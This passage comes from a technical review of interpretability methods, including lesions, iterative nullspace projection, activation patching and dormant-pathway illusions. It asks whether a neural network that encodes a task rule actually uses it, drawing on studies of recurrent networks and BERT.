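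The researchers did not learn a subspace for the context, and their index could not have detected one. Both halves of the task need the context, so removing it should impair both, and the collateral loss would cancel the intended loss in the index. In the last row of the table, removing everything outside the two subspaces lowered both accuracies to about 72%, below the 79% limit for a network without the context. Losing the context could account for much of that drop, but the removal also deletes most of the network's dimensions, so the damage might have other causes. Saha and colleagues say only that this remainder contains or supports information that both functions share or that is redundant.

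They applied the same method to networks trained on 11 of the tasks from the cluster-lesion study. They compared an Anti task with the task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli. One set of networks used the softplus activation function, which doesn't level off at high input, and the other used tanh.

| Kind of subspace | Index, softplus networks | Index, tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units, chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
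| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, lesioning units did not reveal any separation between the tasks, although the tasks relied on largely separate directions. The absence of clusters in these networks therefore doesn't mean that their computations are inseparable. The effect sizes call for some caution because the researchers saved whichever stage of the optimisation gave the largest intended losses, though they measured the final effects on new trials.

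The method also failed on two pairs of tasks where failure would be expected. When the researchers paired the choice task with a version that adds a delay, the highest index at any setting was 0.052 for softplus and zero for tanh. When they paired it with a version in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli, the highest index was 0.048 for softplus and 0.002 for tanh. These failures are reassuring about the method, but the second pair again shows that the index is badly suited to finding a rule. If the instruction to ignore some stimuli had its own subspace, removing it would impair only the task that needs the instruction. Removing any other subspace would not impair the simpler task alone, because the harder task includes the same comparison, so the index would stay near zero.

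### Removing everything that a linear probe can find

If other directions still carry the variable after one is removed, researchers can also keep removing directions until no linear probe can recover it. Elazar and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* using iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict the variable, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated the process with a new classifier on what was left. They stopped when a classifier's accuracy was within one percentage point of always guessing the most common class.

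*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the approach assumes an erasure procedure that removes only the target property. Iterative projection often removes other information too. In the two-unit example, where $h = (R + S,\ R)$, the first round deletes the second unit. The first unit still predicts the rule on 75% of trials, so the next round deletes it too. This leaves nothing, so a loss of accuracy could be due to the loss of $S$.

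Removing directions can do extensive damage to a large model. To erase grammatical dependency labels, such as "subject" and "object", from the last layer of BERT, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of its 768 directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. But it fell to 12.3% when they removed 738 random directions, so most of the damage had little to do with the labels. The difference was much larger for coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Accuracy fell to 61.9% after the researchers removed the 264 directions that their classifiers found, but only to 89.7% after they removed 264 random ones.

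When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, the random control reversed some conclusions. They also tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between the average state for that class and the average for all the others. This corresponds to the middle row of the two-unit table. BERT's accuracy before any removal was again 94.1%.

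| Property | Iterative removal | Same number of random projections | Mean projection | Same number of random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, random projections did more harm than iterative removal, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT uses those properties. Mean projection removed the same properties with 41 and 45 projections instead of 779 and 765, and the matching random projections did almost no harm. These results show that BERT does use dependency labels, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points, not 85. LEACE, a related method proven to remove all linear information about a property, gave similar results. Mean projection needs to remove only one direction for a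 rule with two values, so it would be easy to apply to a recurrent network at every time step.

The phrase markers are the closest parallel in this work to an encoded but unused rule. A probe identified whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Removing the 36 relevant directions from BERT's last layer slightly increased word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%, while removing 36 random directions lowered it to 93.8%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six properties are too few to establish much.

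The removal was harmless when BERT could see the word it had to predict, but the effect depended on the test and the layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing the markers for the starts of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random directions. Removing the markers from middle layers also had a larger effect than removing them from most other layers, which fits their suggestion that BERT processes phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

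Later layers can also restore what a researcher removes. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes of later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Iterative projection removes only what a linear classifier can find, and the next layer can make what remains linearly readable. A recurrent network could do the same at its next time step. If the hidden state contains only $S$ and $RS$, no linear probe would find the rule, but the next update could recover it by multiplying the two, as a flexible probe can. High accuracy on balanced trials after a complete linear erasure could therefore mean that the rule reaches the response in a nonlinear form, or that the cue is still on.

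### Units and directions in a language model

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compares removing units with removing directions in the same model. Oskin trained a language model of 125 million parameters in which some units have a readable logical form. Each of these units takes two quantities, $A$ and $B$, that range from 0 to 1, and computes either $A \cdot B$ ("A and B") or $A \cdot (1 - B)$ ("A and not B"). The model is a transformer, not a recurrent network, but the same question applies to its units.

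One unit in the first layer separated common function words, such as "the", from content words. When Oskin deleted the unit's contribution or reversed its $B$ value, the model's predictions changed by less than 0.001 nats, which is roughly a 0.1% change in the probability of the next word. He then projected the function/content direction out of the layer's whole output, which removes every unit's contribution to it. This raised the model's error 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a unit that tracked sentence boundaries, removing the corresponding direction raised the error 228 times as much as removing a random one.

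Oskin attributes the harmless unit lesions to redundancy and recommends removing directions instead of units. Other lesions fit that explanation. Deleting all the logical units in the first layer raised the loss by 2.23 nats, which divides the probability of the correct word by about nine. Deleting them in every layer raised it by 5.16 nats, well above the total of about 3.5 nats from deleting them in each layer separately, so the layers partly compensate for one another.

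The recommendation has limits. Removing one direction can underestimate a variable's importance as badly as deleting one unit, as it does for the context direction in the Mante task. The figures of 148 and 228 are also ratios to the effect of removing a random direction, which usually carries very little of the activity in a state of 768 numbers. If removing a random direction raised the loss by only 0.00001 nats, an increase 148 times as large would be about 0.0015 nats, hardly more than the limit that Oskin gives for a single unit. Judging how much the model relies on the direction therefore requires the absolute increase in loss as well as the ratio.

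## Evidence from replacing one rule with another

Replacing a rule gives more specific evidence than removing it, because accuracy can fall after a removal even if the network still has the rule. The researcher copies part of the hidden state from a trial under the match rule into a trial under the non-match rule, then lets the network continue. If the network then consistently responds as the match rule requires, the copied part is sufficient to set the rule. General damage would be more likely to make the network guess.

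### The procedure

For the match/non-match task, the steps are:

1. Pair a donor trial under one rule with a recipient trial under the other. Give both the same first picture and the same internal noise, so that only the rule differs during the delay.
2. Choose a moment late in the delay, before the second picture arrives.
3. Overwrite the chosen units or subspace in the recipient with the donor's values.
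4. Let the recipient continue with its own second picture. If the cue is still on, repeat the copy at every step, because the next update could restore the original rule.
5. Score the response by the donor's rule and by the recipient's.

This procedure goes by the names "activation patching" and "interchange intervention". For a single direction $v$ of length 1, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the copy as

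$$h' = h_{\text{rec}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{don}} - v \cdot h_{\text{rec}})\,v.$$

In the earlier three-unit example, the state is $h = R\,(2,2,1) + S\,(1,-2,2)$ and the rule lies along $v = (\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$. Suppose the recipient is a non-match trial with identical pictures, $(-1,-4,1)$, and the donor is a match trial with different pictures, $(1,4,-1)$. Their values along $v$ are $-3$ and $3$, so copying the donor's value to the recipient adds $6v = (4,4,2)$ and gives $(3,0,3)$. This is the state for a match trial with identical pictures, so the copy changes the rule without changing the comparison.

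### Interchange accuracy

The usual score compares the network with a simple model of the task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which asks whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation, describes interchange accuracy as the similarity between the network's outputs and the model's after the same variable has changed in both. In the match task the model is the product $RS$, so after the copy it predicts the donor's rule times the recipient's comparison:

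$$IA = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,Y'_i = R^{\text{don}}_i\,S^{\text{rec}}_i\,\big].$$

Here $Y'_i$ is the network's response on pair $i$ after the copy, and the bracket equals 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample of pairs, since testing every pair would take too long.

With only two rules, half of the randomly sampled pairs share a rule. A carrier that the network ignores passes on all of those pairs and fails on the rest, so it scores about 50%. Pairs with different rules are more informative. The figures below are made up to illustrate the possible results, with 200 such pairs per row. The copy takes place while the second picture is showing, later than the procedure recommends.

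| Units copied (illustrative figures) | Responses that follow the donor's rule when both trials have the same value of $S$ | When the values of $S$ differ | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-selective units | 3 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 3.5% |
| Less selective units that carry the rule | 95 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 94% |
| Units that carry the planned response | 97 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 49.5% |
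| Rule-selective units, with the less selective ones deleted | 52 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 50.5% |

In this imaginary network, the less selective units determine which rule the network follows. The rule-selective units can't do this even without competition from the other units, since the network then performs at chance. If they were a backup, the last row would be close to 100%. The lesion result from AlKhamissi and colleagues doesn't include this pair of tests.

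The third row shows the problem with matching the trials too closely. Copying a planned response makes the recipient produce the donor's response. When both trials have identical pictures, the donor's rule requires that same response, so response units can't be distinguished from rule units. Including pairs with different values of $S$ separates the two, as does copying during the delay, before the network can have planned a response.

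As in the earlier two-unit examples, a low score may mean only that other carriers outweigh the copied one, and a score near 50% may mean that the carriers are equally strong.

Researchers can also search for the subspace to copy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the hidden state that maximises interchange accuracy for a subspace of fixed size. The "boundless" version of the method also learns the size. The search can find a rule spread over many units, but it assumes that variables occupy separate parts of the state. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that this may not hold in real networks. A search that rewards changes in behaviour may also find a way of steering the network that the network never uses.

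### Testing a small circuit by pushing the large one

Langdon and Engel did not swap states between trials, but they tested the same sort of claim: that changing one internal variable changes the choice in a predictable way. Their small circuit for the Mante task obeys

$$\dot x = -x + f(w_{rec}\,x + w_{in}\,u), \qquad z = w_{out}\,x,$$

where $x$ holds the activity of the eight nodes, $u$ is the input, $z$ is the output and $f$ sets negative values to zero. They fitted the connections and the map $Q$ from nodes to units by minimising

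$$L = \sum \lVert y - Qx\rVert^2 + \lVert z - w_{out}\,x\rVert^2$$

over trials and time steps. The first term penalises mismatches with the large network's activity $y$, and the second penalises mismatches with its output.

The fit never uses the large network's weights, so they provide an independent check. If the circuit is right, $Q^{\top}W_{rec}Q$ should be close to $w_{rec}$. The two matrices had a correlation of 0.89.

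Langdon and Engel changed connections to test two predictions. The first was that weakening the motion-context node's inhibition of the colour nodes would let colour influence choices on motion trials. The second was that weakening the excitation from the red node to the "right" choice node would make right choices rarer on colour trials. The matching changes to the large network's weights had the predicted effects. They then fitted circuits to 200 networks trained from different starting weights. The circuits fell into three groups, some more lopsided than others, but context suppressed the irrelevant feature in all three.

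Earlier regression analyses of monkey recordings had found little suppression of this kind. To see why, Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the motion from one of their own networks. The decoder explained about 53% of the variance, and the motion signal along its axis was as strong on colour trials as on motion trials. They then pushed the network's activity towards rightward motion. Pushing it along the circuit's motion axis shifted choices to the right on motion trials, but an equal push along the decoder's axis had little effect.

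This is strong evidence that a direction can encode a variable without driving the response, although the variable is a stimulus feature and not the rule. However, equal pushes may not represent equal changes in motion. If activity naturally varies more along the decoder's axis, the push there was comparatively weak. Copying values from real leftward and rightward trials would allow a fair comparison of the two axes.

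Langdon and Engel used the same method and found suppression in the monkeys' prefrontal activity. They could not perturb the activity of those neurons, so they looked at errors on trials where motion and colour conflicted. The irrelevant feature was less suppressed on error trials than on correct ones, as one would expect if failed suppression causes some of the errors.

### Shuffling activity and synapses between trials

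Some networks can store information in their connections as well as in their activity. In the networks studied in the preprint of *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (Masse, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the strength of each connection changes with recent use. A burst of activity uses up a unit's transmitter but makes its release more likely, so the unit's outgoing connections stay weaker or stronger for seconds. A memory could then remain in the connections after the activity has faded.

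The researchers trained 20 networks of 100 recurrent units to detect whether two motion stimuli, one second apart, had the same direction. There were eight possible directions. Late in the delay, a decoder identified the first direction perfectly from the synapses in every network. It was less than 40% accurate from the activity, and near chance (12.5%) in 15 networks.

Masse and colleagues tested whether the network relied on information stored in its activity or in its synaptic values. They restarted each trial at the onset of the second stimulus in three ways: with its own activity and synaptic values, with activity shuffled among trials, and with synaptic values shuffled among trials. Shuffling replaced a trial's values with those from a randomly chosen trial.

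Accuracy was above 97% with nothing shuffled. In 14 of the 15 networks whose activity held no significant trace of the first direction, shuffling the activity had no significant effect, while shuffling the synapses reduced accuracy to about chance. A probe of the activity alone would have missed the memory these networks relied on.

Here, decoding was a fair guide to what the networks used. Across the 20 networks, the better a decoder could read the direction from the activity, the worse the network performed after the activity was shuffled (a correlation of −0.82). However, the training penalised high activity, which makes a network less likely to keep active traces it doesn't need, so the link might be weaker in networks trained without that penalty.

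The shuffled trials were scored by the original correct answer, not by the donor's. If half the trials are matches, a network that used the donor's direction would be right on one-eighth of match trials and seven-eighths of the others, or 50% overall, the same as a network that was guessing. Scoring the responses by the donor's direction would distinguish the two networks.

In another version of the task, a cue in the middle of the delay indicated the rule, which was to look for either the same direction or one rotated by 90°. All 20 networks kept some information about the first direction in their activity, and shuffling either store significantly lowered accuracy under both rules. This doesn't show where the rule was stored, because shuffling trials regardless of rule or direction swaps both at once. Shuffling only among trials with the same first direction would isolate the rule.

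In another task, the network compared three test stimuli in turn with one sample, and its synapses also held information it no longer needed. While the second test stimulus was showing, a decoder could still read the first almost perfectly from the synapses. The synapses encoded samples and tests in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.919 on a scale where 1 means identical. This similarity was harmless because a non-matching test stimulus never appeared twice in a trial. When Masse and colleagues trained networks on a version with such repeats, the similarity was only 0.232. The leftover trace in the original networks may therefore have been able to affect responses on trials that their task never included.

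### Switching behaviour through a dormant pathway

Even if a replacement reliably switches the rule, it may not act on the carrier that the network normally relies on. Makelov and colleagues showed that a single direction can combine two unrelated components: one that differs between the two trials but doesn't affect the output, and one that could affect the output but is normally inactive. Copying the activity along that direction uses the difference in the first component to activate the second.

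Consider a network with three units. Unit $h_1$ equals the rule, $h_2$ is always 0 and $h_3$ equals the rule. The network applies the rule given by the sign of

$$D = 3h_2 + h_3,$$

so $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant and $h_3$ does all the work. The recipient is a non-match trial, $(-1, 0, -1)$, and the donor is a match trial, $(1, 0, 1)$.

| Copied from the match trial | Resulting state | $D$ | Rule applied |
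|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | Non-match |
| $h_1$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | Non-match |
| $h_2$ | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | Non-match |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | Non-match |
| The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1, −1) | 2 | Match |
| $h_3$ | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | Match |

The direction in the fifth row affects responses only by giving $h_2$ a value that never occurs on the task. Even so, it would have an interchange accuracy of 100%, and a probe could read the rule from it without error. Removing it doesn't reveal the problem either, because projecting it out of the non-match state leaves $(-0.5, 0.5, -1)$, so $D = 0.5$ and the network again applies the wrong rule. The direction even counts as used under the definition of use as an effect on responses with everything else fixed.

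Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a language model that had to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Distributed alignment search produced a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, in a layer that contributes very little to this task. They argue that editing a layer's weights may also open a dormant pathway, which could explain why such edits can change a fact in a language model even if the layer doesn't store it.

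Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute what should count as an illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition. They attribute the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the subspaces.

A small example supports the objection about the definition. Let units $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal the rule, and let $D = 3a - 3b + c$. Copying $a$ alone from a match trial into a non-match trial gives $D = 3 + 3 - 1 = 5$ and switches the rule, so it is natural to call $a$ a real carrier, opposed by $b$. Up to scale, the direction of $a$ is the sum of $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,-1,0)$. The state varies with the rule along the first without affecting $D$, and never varies along the second, where a change would affect $D$. Unit $a$ therefore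 meets the definition of an illusion, although it is an ordinary unit with a strong connection to the output.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can describe their cases as two pathways that cancel, but they consider it implausible that so many layers would contain perfectly cancelling pairs. Their argument seems right for a direction that an optimiser has assembled from thousands of possibilities, but less so for a pair of units that a researcher has identified independently. Either way, a switch in behaviour shows only that the copied part can set the rule, not that it normally does.

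Several checks make the stronger conclusion safer:

- Copy the whole layer or group of units that contains the direction. In the three-unit network, copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together has no effect, which is suspicious when a direction within them switches the rule. Real carriers that oppose each other can give the same pattern, so this check calls for further tests and doesn't settle the matter.
- Use the weights to discard the part of the direction that the rest of the network can't read, then copy what remains. Here that leaves $h_2$, which is the same on both trials, so the effect vanishes.
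- Compare the altered state with states from ordinary trials. The value $h_2 = 1$ would stand out at once.
- Look for other evidence of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues did this for a direction in the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Prior analysis of the circuit told them where the order of the names should appear, and further experiments confirmed the direction's role. They consider this location less prone to the illusion.

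Plain recurrent networks may also be less prone to this illusion. The hidden layers that Makelov and colleagues discuss contain many directions with no effect on the next stage. A layer of 3,072 units feeding 768 outputs has at least 2,304 independent directions of this kind. The recurrent weights form a square matrix, which usually has none, though it may transmit some directions very weakly. In a large random matrix, about one direction in eight is transmitted at less than a fifth of the root-mean-square strength. An optimiser could combine a weakly transmitted direction with a dormant one, so the checks are still worth making.

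The objection matters less for a claim that rule-selective units are unused, because a dormant pathway makes unused carriers look used.

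## Why training can leave a rule encoded but unused

A network's recurrent weights spread a cue to many units within a few time steps, whether or not the response depends on those units. Training changes only what affects the training objective, so it can leave traces of the cue in units the response doesn't depend on. In a linear network, one can calculate exactly which traces are harmless.

### Directions that never reach the output

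Without the nonlinearity and the biases, and with a step long enough for old drive to fade completely, the equations of a recurrent network reduce to

$$h_t = W h_{t-1} + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t,$$

where $W$, $B$ and $C$ hold the recurrent, input and output weights. Suppose a researcher adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ of a direction $v$ to the hidden state and lets the network run on with the same inputs. One step later the addition has become $\varepsilon Wv$, and $k$ steps later it is $\varepsilon W^k v$. It therefore changes the output at that moment by

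$$\varepsilon\, C W^k v.$$

If this is zero for every $k \ge 0$, nothing added to the state along $v$ can affect the output. Control theorists call such a direction unobservable. In a network of $n$ units, we only need to check $k = 0$ to $n-1$, because every higher power of $W$ is a linear combination of the lower ones. A direction is reachable if some sequence of inputs can push the state along it, so it must be a linear combination of the columns of $B$, $WB$, $W^2B$ and so on. If a cue encodes the rule along a reachable but unobservable direction, a probe can decode the rule there, but that activity never affects the output.

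A system of three units shows how this can happen:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = (1,\ 0,\ 0).$$

The cue enters $h_2$, which feeds into $h_1$ and $h_3$. The output depends only on $h_1$. If the cue is $R$ at step 0 and absent afterwards, the rule spreads as follows.

| Step | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
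|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $R$ | 0 |
| 1 | $0.5R$ | $0.5R$ | $R$ |
| 2 | $0.5R$ | $0.25R$ | $1.3R$ |
| 3 | $0.375R$ | $0.125R$ | $1.29R$ |

From step 1 onwards, $h_3$ differs more between the rules than either of the other units does. Yet it has no output weight and feeds only itself, so $CW^k v = 0$ for its direction $v$ at every $k$, and changing its value cannot change the output. Unit $h_2$ has no output weight either, but it affects the output one step later because $CWv = 0.5$ for its direction.

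An unobservable direction can span several units. Suppose two units fade at the same rate and the output is $h_1 - h_2$. If the cue adds $R$ to both units and some evidence $e$ goes only to $h_1$, the state is $(R+e,\ R)$ and the output is $e$. The rule cancels in the output, although a probe can read it from $h_2$ without error. Deleting $h_2$ would leave an output of $R + e$, so the lesion would create a dependence on the rule that the intact network did not have. A researcher could easily mistake that dependence for evidence that the network had been using the rule.

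Exact cancellation and exact zeros are unusual in a large trained network, where almost every direction has some slight effect. A graded measure is therefore more useful:

$$G(v) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \lVert C W^k v \rVert^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of steps left before the response. If $h_3$ in the three-unit system had a weight of 0.01 onto $h_1$, it would no longer be unobservable, but with three steps left its $G$ would be about 1,500 times smaller than that of $h_2$. The limit $K$ matters because a signal that would reach the output only after the response has no effect on the trial.

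### When a rule acts as a gate

The linear test can also miss a rule that the network depends on completely. Let $a$ and $b$ be two stimuli and $r$ a rule unit, each with the value 0 or 1, in a network with

$$u_1 = \max(0,\ a + r - 1), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\ b - r), \qquad y = u_1 + u_2.$$

When $r = 1$, the second unit is silent and the output is $a$; when $r = 0$, the first unit is silent and the output is $b$. The rule thus determines which stimulus the output follows. But $r$ has no weight onto $y$, and its weights onto $u_1$ and $u_2$ are $+1$ and $-1$, which cancel when the output adds the two units. A researcher who applied the linear condition to these weights would get zero at every step and conclude that the rule is unobservable.

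Without the two $\max$ operations, that verdict would be correct, because $y$ would equal $a + b - 1$ whatever the rule. In a linear network the contributions of the rule and the stimuli add, so the rule can shift the output but can't select a stimulus. Such a network couldn't do the match/non-match task either, because even with a threshold on its output, it could get at most three of the four combinations of rule and comparison right.

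In a nonlinear network, a small change also passes through the slope of each unit's activation function. Write $D_t$ for the diagonal matrix of these slopes at step $t$. The effect on the output after $k$ steps is then

$$\varepsilon\, C\, D_{t+k} W \cdots D_{t+1} W\, v.$$

The slopes depend on the inputs, so a direction may have no effect on one trial and a large effect on another. For units like $u_1$ and $u_2$, the slope is 0 or 1.

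In the gating network, changing $r$ alters the output only when $a$ and $b$ differ. Before the stimuli arrive, both are zero and so is the output, whatever the rule. A researcher who swapped the rule during the delay and checked the output only then would wrongly conclude that the rule was unused. As in the linear case, a unit with no chain of connections to the output, such as $h_3$, can't affect the response in a nonlinear network.

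### Why training does not clear the traces away

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight according to its effect on the loss (the error that training reduces). For the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \sum_t \delta_i(t)\, h_j(t-1),$$

where $\delta_i(t)$ is the effect on the loss of a small change in unit $i$'s drive at time $t$. If unit $i$ can't influence the output, $\delta_i$ is always zero and its incoming weights never change. Whatever mixture of cue and stimuli it received from its random starting weights, it still receives after training.

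Most units start with some path to the output, so training could increase their influence on it. It does so when a unit's activity correlates with the remaining errors. But once other units have solved the task, few errors remain and the weights barely change. A unit that has not gained influence by then may keep a strong rule signal but only weak connections to the output.

Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, tested what removes such traces by varying two common ingredients of training. Each trial of their task begins with one of two colours. A square or a diamond with thick or thin lines then appears while the colour stays on, and the network has to report whether the trial will be rewarded. With one colour, the square earns a reward and the diamond doesn't, and with the other colour it is the reverse. Line width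 never matters. Colour therefore acts like a rule cue, since it determines what the shape means.

The networks had 50 units whose activity equals their drive, or zero if the drive is negative. Each unit received random noise of strength $\sigma$, and training minimised

$$L = \int_{\text{reward period}} H(c, z(t))\,dt + \frac{\lambda}{2}\int_{\text{whole trial}} \lVert r(t)\rVert^2\,dt.$$

Here $H$ measures the error of the output $z$ against the correct answer $c$, $r$ is the vector of activities, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on activity. The researchers trained ten networks at each of 25 combinations of noise and penalty, then tried to decode colour just before the shape appeared and width just before the stimuli disappeared.

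| Noise | Activity penalty | Colour, before the shape appears | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Strongly encoded | Strongly encoded |
| High | Low | Strongly encoded | Weakly encoded |
| Low | High | Strongly encoded | Weakly encoded |
| Medium | Medium | Weakly encoded | Weakly encoded |

Nearly all the networks performed well, except where noise and penalty were both high. Accuracy therefore had little to do with how much irrelevant information a network kept. Width was never easier to decode than early colour, and decoding accuracy for both always stayed at least slightly above chance. The researchers did not intervene on the width signal, but it can't have changed many answers in a network that is almost always right.

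The traces seem to come largely from the random starting weights. When Stroud and colleagues set the input weights to zero before training, decoding accuracy for width stayed close to chance throughout. When they started with large random input weights, every feature was perfectly decodable from the start, and training made no significant difference during the stimulus periods.

A rough calculation shows why a weak penalty may achieve so little. If a useless signal of size $s$ adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}s^2$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the signal by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each update. After 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.01, less than 1% of the signal would remain with the study's highest penalty ($\lambda = 0.05$), and 95% would remain with its lowest ($\lambda = 0.0005$). Real training adjusts weights rather than the signals themselves, but the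 study's results differ in the same direction.

In the researchers' own theory of a simpler linear network with one relevant and one irrelevant stimulus, the best solution doesn't encode the irrelevant stimulus at all. But the objective can be nearly flat around that solution, so noisy training may similarly leave some of the irrelevant signal in the network.

An activity penalty does not remove redundant carriers as readily as idle ones. Suppose the output needs a rule signal of total strength 1 from units with fixed output weights $w_i$. The signals $s_i$ that achieve this at the lowest cost in activity are

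$$s_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

A strong activity penalty should silence a unit with no output weight. In the earlier two-unit example, the penalty would silence the idle unit in network B but leave both units in network A fully active. A rule-selective unit that remains active under such a penalty is therefore more likely to be redundant than irrelevant.

The penalty can also hide a rule that the network needs. In two-unit versions of the medium setting, the colour typically pushed both units' drive below zero, so they were silent until the shape appeared. Suppose one colour gives a unit a drive of $-1$ and the other gives $-2$. The unit's activity is zero for both, so a probe of activity can't distinguish the colours. If the shape then adds 1.5, the drives become $0.5$ and $-0.5$, and only the first colour produces activity. Across the settings of the larger networks, early colour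 decoding was lower where more of the colour inputs were negative (correlation −0.9).

Stroud and colleagues compared the networks with 376 prefrontal neurons recorded while two monkeys learned the same associations. Early colour and width both became harder to decode with learning, as they did in the medium setting. The evidence that the monkeys' neurons used the networks' mechanism was rated "incomplete" in the published *eLife* assessment. The monkeys did not have to respond, so the recordings can't link these signals to choices.

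### Different activity, same function

Even when a network has to encode a variable somewhere, the task may leave it almost free to choose how. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network with enough hidden units. The hidden activity is $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $W_2 h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1,$$

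so replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activity without changing the output.

Inputs that are irrelevant to the task add further freedom because they can enter the hidden layer through almost arbitrary weights, provided the output weights can cancel any part that overlaps with the relevant signal. The network whose output was $h_1 - h_2$ used the same kind of cancellation. To show how little the task constrains the hidden layer, the researchers found a solution in which the hidden states of items from a hierarchical classification task formed the outline of an elephant.

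Representational similarity analysis, a popular way of comparing networks and brains, can be misleading for this reason. It compares the activity patterns for every pair of trials, for instance by their dot product. Suppose one network's hidden state is $(S, 0)$ and another's is $(S, 5R)$, and both output the first unit, so they compute the same function. For two trials with the same comparison but different rules, the dot product is 1 in the first network and $1 - 25 = -24$ in the second. The second network appears to organise its activity mainly by the rule, although its output does not depend on the rule. Two networks with the same hidden state $(S, R)$ could also output different variables, so identical activity does not imply the same function.

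Braun and colleagues found the same problem with linear predictivity, which measures how well a regression predicts one network's activity from another's. The score depended mainly on how constrained each network's solution was, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

Noise in the inputs doesn't remove the freedom. In their analysis it adds an error proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, which depends only on the overall function and not on how the hidden layer implements it. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

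$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right),$$

where $X$ contains the inputs and $c$ is a constant. The first term is the total hidden activity, so even activity that the output ignores becomes costly. An idle unit has an output weight of zero only on average once the weights are noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the unit's activity is $\pm 1$, it adds 0.01 to the squared error of the output. Robustness to weight noise therefore favours solutions without idle carriers.

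The researchers tested this in nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden units, trained to classify handwritten digits. In some networks they added irrelevant "nuisance" units, which had arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weights. In others they created redundant units by duplicating existing ones and halving the outgoing weights of each original and copy. Neither change affected the output. When they added noise to the weights, both kinds of network lost accuracy faster than the originals. The networks with duplicated units lost accuracy more slowly than those with nuisance units because the noise partly averaged out across copies.

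These constructions prove that such solutions exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. The study does not address how a network would arrive at a given solution, and when the researchers trained digit networks from small starting weights, the networks' activity came to reflect the task. The networks in the study are also feedforward rather than recurrent.

Some evidence suggests that recurrent networks trained by different methods can develop different activity for the same task. McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021), in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, trained 1,920 networks of 50 units with several learning methods, stopping once accuracy passed 90%. In one set of tasks, a context signal indicated which of several noisy inputs to accumulate. The researchers compared networks trained by gradient descent with those produced by a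 genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best networks and randomly perturbs their weights.

With two contexts, activity in the two groups was fairly similar, with a separation score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (the maximum). With six contexts, the score rose to 0.44. The same score for the networks' attractors, the stable states their activity settles into, never exceeded about 0.03. Training by different methods thus produced distinct activity but similar dynamics. The pattern a probe finds may therefore depend on the training method as well as the task, though these results don't show that any of the activity was unused.

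### Connections that a network can lose

If a direction of activity has no effect on the output, the connections that write to it should be removable. In the three-unit system, deleting the weight from $h_2$ to $h_3$ would erase the rule from $h_3$ without affecting the output. Removing connections is therefore another way to look for unneeded traces. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* shows that trained recurrent networks can contain large groups of removable connections.

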